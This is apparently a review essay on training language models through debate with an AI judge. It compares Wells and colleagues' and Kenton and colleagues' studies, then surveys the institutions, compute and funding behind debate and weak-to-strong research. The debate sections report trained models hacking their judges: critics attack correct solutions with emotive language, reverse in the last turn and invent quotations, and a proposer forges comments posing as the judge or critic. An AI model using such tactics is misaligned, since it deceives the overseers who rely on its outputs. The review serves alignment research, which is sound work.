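Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. One copy of the model proposed a solution and another argued that it was wrong. In the short version of the debate, the judge decided after this critique. In the long version, the proposer replied and the critic responded once more before the judge decided. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B-A3B itself in another.

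For comparison, they trained the proposer without a critic in two ways. In one, the reward was the judge's verdict on the solution alone, which is plain RLAIF. In the other, the reward came from the answer key, which gives an approximate ceiling for training with a judge.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With Llama as the judge, both forms of debate reached a final accuracy between that of RLAIF and the ceiling. With Qwen as the judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, because Qwen could already distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training.

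At the same time, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the long debates with Llama as judge, they worsened sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because Llama rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. In long debates, the critic also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then call the solution incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same tactics took longer to mislead the stronger judge.

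Accuracy can keep rising even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, because training compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.125, so correct solutions still score above average and wrong ones below it. Spurious critiques shrink this difference, which makes learning slower and noisier, but they would push training in the wrong direction only if the judge approved wrong solutions more often than correct ones.

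Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules. The critic speaks last and gains only when the solution is rejected, so it has no incentive to be honest. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks under the same rules. Possible fixes include penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both players submit their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these fixes would produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

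The accuracy gains are preliminary. The published curves come from one random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than the RLAIF baseline prompts. The team had not yet tried a critic that does not learn, so the runs can't show how much competition between two learning players contributed to the gains.

### DeepMind's runs on harder problems

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed, judged each exchange eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six favourable verdicts out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

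Flash Lite, the judge, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level but overtook it after a little training, so the judge soon became the weaker model, as the experiment required.

Under plain RLAIF, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

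MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves 70 of those and 10 of the 25 incorrect ones has an MCC of 0.58. If it later approves 74 correct solutions and 22 incorrect ones, the proposer's reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, but the MCC falls to 0.24.

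The proposer raised its reward partly by writing comments that posed as the judge's or an imaginary critic's. It did this in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the problem is to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. But letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon or have been typed before lunch, so the correct answer is 704. The proposer also included invented remarks in which the critic and the judge found the logic sound, and the judge approved the solution.

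With a real critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly but reached a higher peak, where it levelled off about 40% of the way through the run. Most of the remaining computation therefore went to confirming that the gain lasted. This stability matters more than a slightly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop an RLAIF run.

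### What the 45% means

Kenton and colleagues measure the gain by PGR, calculated from peak validation accuracies. The PGR was 0.7474 for debate, 0.7263 for RLAIF and 0.7730 for training on the answer key.

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or 2.1 percentage points. This study measures the gap from the accuracy of a student trained with RLAIF, whereas weak-to-strong experiments measure it from the supervisor's own accuracy. If the gap were measured from the judge's 66.7% accuracy, PGR would be 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for RLAIF. The study's 45% figure therefore isn't comparable to a PGR of 0.45 from a weak-to-strong experiment.

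The small denominator also makes the figure imprecise. The confidence limits that Kenton and colleagues report imply a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 74%. That interval is too narrow because, as they acknowledge, their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three RLAIF runs and four debate runs, but the ceiling comes from a single run.

### Critiques of at most 150 words

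DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge, in this case through its bias toward long critiques. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution first and can adapt its critique, while the proposer must prepare for any objection.

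The main experiments set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and penalized critiques more the further they exceeded it. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits led to similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

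A short critique can expose a serious error. One problem was to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer had to ensure that a cubic equation had three positive roots, but checked only that its derivative had a real root. In under 100 words, the critic correctly pointed out that at the proposer's chosen value the cubic has just one real root, so the claimed minimum is impossible. The judge rejected the solution. However, explaining a subtle error in a long argument might take more than the 150 words allowed, and Kenton and colleagues consider this a real drawback of the limit.

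The standard prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to attack. Some of its objections exposed skipped steps, while others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Kenton and colleagues accept this to some extent, because a developer would deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. But the proposer and critic share one set of parameters, and neither 2026 study tested whether misleading habits the model learns as a critic carry over to its other work after deployment.

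The judge may limit how much a critic can learn. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly. The judge may have been too noisy or may have changed its verdict too rarely. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that noise in a verifier's feedback can reduce the accuracy of learning disproportionately. It also finds that having the two agents compete can be worse than having them cooperate.

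### When another round helps

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, RLAIF led to hacking very quickly, and one critique helped less than with the normal judge. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer brought accuracy almost back to the level of a single critique with the normal judge. The rebuttal had no benefit in preliminary runs with the normal judge.

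A longer debate can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, but it takes more computation. These runs trained one randomly chosen turn per question, so adding a rebuttal cut the first solution's share of the batch from a half to a third. Accuracy improved even though the debaters used uglier tactics than with the normal judge. The critic made up quotations from the solution, and the proposer answered with accusations and text in capital letters.

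Two alternatives without a critic used less compute but failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than plain RLAIF. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined more steeply.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
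| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight verdicts per exchange |
| Problems | Two hardest levels of MATH | Harder, similar to AIME |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No length limit for the critic |
| Training method | Standard policy-gradient algorithm on a hosted service | Proprietary algorithm, all parameters |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens, or about 575 words | 50, 100 or 150 words |
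| Judge during debate training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed accurate for much longer than under RLAIF |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose | Rose, then held steady |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the MATH problems and correctly judge most solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the accuracy gain could then come from learning to fit solutions within that limit, which would be of little use to a model without it.

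A nearly saturated task could also explain the critic's behaviour. If the critic can already find almost every real error, it has little to gain from getting better at mathematics, but it can still win more often by persuading the judge to reject correct solutions. Wells and colleagues' results with Qwen as the judge support the claim about saturation. Wells and colleagues also report difficulty finding datasets that leave large open-weight models room to improve.

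But judge hacking does not require an easy task. DeepMind's critic also came to dominate the game when there was no limit on how much it could write, even though DeepMind used a more capable model, harder problems and full-parameter training. This supports Wells and colleagues' view that the rules cause the problem. Wells and colleagues let their critic write nearly four times as much per turn as DeepMind's longest limit allowed, and gave it two turns in the long debates.

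Model size is one of at least six things that differ between the studies, and no experiment has changed them one at a time. A small group could test one of them by repeating the Qwen runs with DeepMind's word limits. Testing three limits with three seeds each would take nine runs and cost at most $2,250 at Wells and colleagues' prices. If the critic stopped hacking the judge, the word limit would probably explain why DeepMind's runs did better. If it didn't stop, the easier task or the weaker judge would be a more plausible explanation.

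Testing DeepMind's explanation would cost more. A run that gave each player 8,000 tokens of private reasoning instead of 768 would cost about $950, and the problems would also have to be harder.

The amount of data may matter too. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a random 20% of their problems, the whole process sped up and results on new problems were worse. A small laboratory that saves money by using fewer problems may therefore see reward hacking sooner.

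Carro and colleagues, who discuss both studies, still consider judge exploitation an open problem.

### What outsiders can repeat

Arnesen and colleagues released their code and used debater models that anyone can download. Their judge was a fine-tuned version of a proprietary model, so repeating the experiment exactly depends on OpenAI continuing to offer it. Wells and colleagues published their prompts, batch sizes, token counts and prices, along with transcripts from six stages of training. Repeating their runs would cost a few thousand dollars.

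The DeepMind study is much harder to reproduce because its starting model, maths dataset and reinforcement learning algorithm are all proprietary. Kenton and colleagues did publish the full prompts, the reward rules, the way they pooled their runs and several transcripts, and the judge is publicly available. Another group could apply the same protocol to an open-weight model, which would test the idea but not verify DeepMind's own numbers.

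The paper also gives no total for the compute. It reports progress as a percentage of the run, so readers can't calculate the compute from the number of steps. It does explain why debate needs more compute than RLAIF. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Together, these changes could make the proposer learn up to eight times more slowly per step, though the actual slowdown may have been smaller. Giving the two players separate parameters might stop them interfering with each other's learning, but would double the memory needed.

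### Small models and a stronger examiner

Developers want debate mainly for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research. For those tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training a small policy model with a small judge, then checking the results with a more powerful judge not used in training. The stronger judge would stand in for the answer key, much as the larger reward model did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

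This would let groups that can't train a frontier model run the experiments. The stronger judge would also evaluate few outputs. Checking 500 answers at each of ten points in a run takes 5,000 verdicts, whereas giving eight verdicts on each of 51,200 debates would take about 410,000. A group could buy the 5,000 verdicts from a company without needing access to the model's parameters.

The check works only if the stronger judge isn't misled by the same features of an answer as the smaller one. Long, confident answers may impress both judges, and the stronger judge's scores would then rise without any real improvement. A sensible first step would be to run the procedure on mathematics and compare the stronger judge's scores with the answer key, especially late in an RLAIF run, when the smaller judge is already approving wrong solutions. Even if the scores match the key closely, the result might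 not carry over to research or writing, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect.

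## Which groups ran the studies, and with whose models

If compute decided who could do this research, we would expect companies to have run the studies that needed a lot of it and other groups to have run those that needed little. The table lists who ran the main studies and the resources they had. An API is the interface through which a developer sells its model's outputs. A dash means unknown.

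| Study | Institutions | Strongest model | Access | Judge | Stated costs and named support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022, two studies) | New York University (NYU) | None | None needed | People | First study: $18 per story to writers, plus bonuses |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | NYU | GPT-4 | API | People | — |
| Burns and colleagues (2023) | OpenAI | GPT-4 base model | Own unreleased models | None (answer key) | — |
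| Khan and colleagues (2024) | University College London, Anthropic and others | GPT-4-Turbo | API | People and models | $35 an hour to judges |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Own model, outputs only | Models | — |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | NYU | GPT-4-Turbo, as judge | Open weights for the debater, OpenAI's service for the judge | Model | OpenAI API credits, NYU computing centre |
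| EleutherAI (2024) | EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | Open weights | None (answer key) | — |
| Lang and colleagues (2025) | Alibaba | 14-billion-parameter Qwen | Open weights | None (answer key) | — |
| Wen and colleagues (2026) | Anthropic and its Fellows Program | Claude Opus 4.6, as researcher | Open weights for the search, own model for one trial | None (answer key) | $18,000 for the search |
| Wells and colleagues (2026) | — | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Open weights on a hosted training service | Models | About $250 per 100-step run |
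| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | Palaestra Research and one other author | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | API and open weights | Models | Coefficient Giving, Thinking Machines API credits |
| Arcadia Alignment (2026) | Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API for debaters, open weights for judges | Models | About $500 a question |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Own model, all parameters trained | Model | — |
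| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Universities and institutes in Argentina, Italy, Spain and France | Claude Opus 4.5, as debater | API and open weights | People and models | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour to judges; two funders and Anthropic API credits |

The company studies didn't consistently cost more than the university ones. For its search, Anthropic trained two models that a university could have trained, and Alibaba's researchers worked on a single machine. Khan and colleagues' judges cost at least $35,000, about six times the $5,700 estimated earlier for fine-tuning GPT-4 on all of OpenAI's language datasets. The $5,700 leaves out OpenAI's chess and reward-modelling experiments and all its early exploration, so the two sums aren't strictly comparable. But the difference is large enough that running costs poorly explain why OpenAI did the weak-to-strong experiments and a university did the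 first debates.

### Training a model that someone else owns

Four of the studies involved training a proprietary model, and in three of them the model's owner did the training: OpenAI with its GPT-4 family, Google DeepMind with its Gemini model in 2026, and Anthropic in the single trial on Claude Sonnet 4.

The fourth was the NYU study by Arnesen and colleagues, which fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as its judge on the team's own transcripts, while OpenAI kept the parameters. An owner can therefore let outsiders train a model without releasing it, so outsiders can do some of the work that seems limited to developers if the developer gives permission.

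A family of base models spanning a wide range of pretraining compute was harder to get. The pretraining compute of OpenAI's models varied by a factor of about ten million. The six Pythia models that Mallen and colleagues used were all trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute varies only with their size, by a factor of about 29.

Almost all the cost of building a wider family of models would come from its largest member. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4's pretraining took around 2 × 10^25 operations. At the speed and rental rate used earlier, that comes to 14 million GPU-hours and $22 million, nearly 4,000 times the estimate for the fine-tuning. So compute limited who could run the 2023 experiments because the models were expensive to make, and OpenAI had already paid to make them for other reasons.

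DeepMind's 2026 debate training is the one experiment that may have been too expensive for other groups to run. DeepMind trained every parameter of a far more capable model than Wells and colleagues used, and probably trained it for much longer. It didn't publish a compute total, so it's hard to say whether a well-funded university could have paid for an equivalent run on an open-weight model.

Working at a developer doesn't guarantee full access to its models. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues could not get word probabilities from the model they used as a debater, even though their employer had made it. Wen and colleagues did part of their work in Anthropic's Fellows Program, which brings in researchers from outside the company. In their search, however, they trained only open-weight models that a university group could also download.

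### What a group can do with an API

Researchers outside the AI companies could prompt models much stronger than any they could train. The best example is the study by Carro and colleagues, which used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Its 17 authors worked mostly at universities and public research institutes, and the University of Buenos Aires ethics committee approved the experiments. The team calculated beforehand that it needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and it had 507. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper.

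A Brazilian centre for the study of AI governance funded the project, and the Kairos Pathfinder Program gave further support. The project won the Anthropic credits when Zurich AI Safety picked it as one of the outstanding submissions to the group's Swiss AI Safety Day.

Elasky and colleagues likewise tested the strongest models in their study through APIs. These groups could read the models' arguments and show them to a judge, but unlike the companies, they couldn't change the models' parameters and often couldn't see their probabilities. Consistent with this, most of the outside work measured how well judges do with arguments written by existing models, while the largest experiments on what training does to a model came from the companies.

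There are exceptions in both directions: Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater at a university and Wells and colleagues trained one on a rented service, while DeepMind trained no models for its 2024 study. Compute and access may have influenced what each group studied more than whether it took part.

### Where cost or access changed a design

All of this is inferred from affiliations and prices. Researchers' own statements are better evidence, and a few have said that money or access changed what they did.

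Arcadia Alignment is the most explicit about cost. The team turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning because of cost, used only open-weight judges partly for the same reason, and called deeper debates "prohibitively expensive". Cost also affected the choice of method, since the team presents sampling as a cheap way to investigate debate training before committing to a full run.

For Engels and colleagues the obstacle was permission, because they could not fine-tune the proprietary models in their games.

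The evidence from Elasky and colleagues is more mixed. They want to train models in adversarial and cooperative forms of debate, and warned that this "might be expensive". Julian Michael, who had worked on the NYU studies of debate training and human judging, wondered in a comment on their post whether Tinker would make such experiments easier. Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines, handles the infrastructure for training open-weight models. His question suggests that the engineering is a separate obstacle, which a grant for GPU time would not remove.

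The same team also listed what it had abandoned. It dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because too many of the answer labels were wrong, and four other datasets because its models already scored about as high as the labels allowed. An early format with two proposers failed because neither had any reason to engage with the other's solution. The team did not mention cost, and finding questions that were both hard and correctly labelled seems to have been a bigger problem for it than paying for the answers.

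The nonprofit Center for AI Safety makes the broadest claim, stating on its *Compute Cluster* page that many researchers outside industry can't pursue advanced safety research because large models are expensive and cumbersome to run. That is plausible for work that trains large models. But the centre was explaining why it gives away computing time, and it doesn't name a debate or weak-to-strong study that didn't go ahead.

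None of these researchers describes a study that stopped because the compute ran out. This is weak evidence that it never happened, since groups rarely publish anything about experiments they couldn't afford to run. Rejected grant applications would be a better source.

### The same few people

Interest in the problem explains who ran many of the studies in the table. Samuel Bowman is an author of all four human-judged debate studies from 2022 to 2024, including the two that found no benefit. Julian Michael and David Rein worked at NYU on the human debates and then on training models to debate.

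Companies and universities also shared ideas without sharing models. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman credited a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to turn the debate agenda into a coherent plan. Carro and colleagues tested the use of several judges, and cite the research priorities of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) among the sources that had suggested it.

Shared authorship makes affiliation a poor measure of what a study needed. If Bowman's group had worked on something else in 2021, there might have been no human-judged debates at NYU, whatever its computing budget. Compute may still have influenced which groups ran the studies, because people who care about a problem may move to organizations that have the models.

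A university also has some advantages in this work. NYU had a debate team whose members could come in every week for months. Carro and colleagues ran live group discussions, each with a neutral coordinator and two to four people who had to be online at the same time. This kind of work takes researchers' time that more GPUs can't replace. Burns and colleagues say one advantage of their own design is that it needs no human participants and so gives quick feedback. A company with plenty of hardware has good reason to prefer such an experiment, even if it could easily afford to pay judges.

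The groups also had access to different data. Only OpenAI could test weak-to-strong training on the preference data used for ChatGPT. An outsider with unlimited compute could have repeated the language and chess experiments on other models, but would have needed other preference data to repeat the ChatGPT experiment.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate, thinks later experiments on scalable oversight were "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. These are long, flawed arguments in which even an honest debater can't locate the error. He hoped for more debate experiments with human participants and for datasets built to expose the problem. Both would cost money, mostly for people's time.

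### Grants, credits and clusters

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, launched a $10 million grant programme to lower the barrier to alignment research. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The preferred topics included weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight.

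Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for compute and research costs. That $75,000 would pay for 300 training runs at the price Wells and colleagues report, if the student spent it all on training. A student with this fellowship could have paid for most of the small-model experiments described here many times over. The fellowship did not include access to GPT-4's parameters. OpenAI published these terms before making any awards, so they show what it hoped to fund, not which studies the programme made possible.

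The Center for AI Safety gives safety researchers free use of a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An A100 runs at about a third of the speed of an H100, so the cluster could do the computation for fine-tuning GPT-4 on OpenAI's 22 language datasets in about two days. Memory would be a tighter limit. Ordinary fine-tuning stores around 16 bytes per parameter, or 32 terabytes for a model with 2 trillion parameters, and the cluster has about 20 terabytes. LoRA needs much less memory and should fit, but researchers would still need GPT-4's weights.

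By April 2025 the cluster was closed to new applicants, and limited capacity had restricted the scheme mainly to professors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form. The cluster still appeared on the center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, in June 2026, so it may still serve existing projects, but a new group could not have counted on access.

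Three of the studies in the table used credits from model companies, which are a smaller kind of help. OpenAI gave credits to Arnesen and colleagues, Anthropic to Carro and colleagues, and Thinking Machines to Elasky and colleagues. Credits suit inference-only debates well because the cost of those is mostly API calls. But they work only on the donor's own service, so they give access only to that company's models.

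Public funding came later, when AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million after new partners joined. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the Alignment Project can also provide dedicated cloud computing.

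Debate is only a small part of what such a fund covers. The first 60 projects range across mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and none of the three that AISI describes in detail is a debate study. The closest is a system from the nonprofit LawZero in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Over 700 applicants received no grant, so research money was scarce, but the totals don't show how many wanted money for compute.

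The developers fund part of this. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the grant as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside frontier laboratories. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners.

Private philanthropy has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder, which supported the work at Palaestra Research, now encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries, and thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, money for compute was becoming easier to find in 2026 while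 experienced researchers remained scarce.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Irving. He had previously worked at several AI laboratories and at AISI, as he says in a public debate recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). The grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base includes a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere.

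Resolution says the large gap in capital between nonprofits and frontier companies has held back the field. No one else in debate research has said so strongly that resources matter. It plans to spend on AI tokens for theoretical work and on GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments. It will pay well above nonprofit and academic salaries but won't match frontier companies' equity. The base grant alone is almost five times the estimated $22 million cost of pretraining a model on the scale of GPT-4, but Resolution has ruled out large training runs. It would therefore still need models trained by others for an experiment across a wide family of base models.
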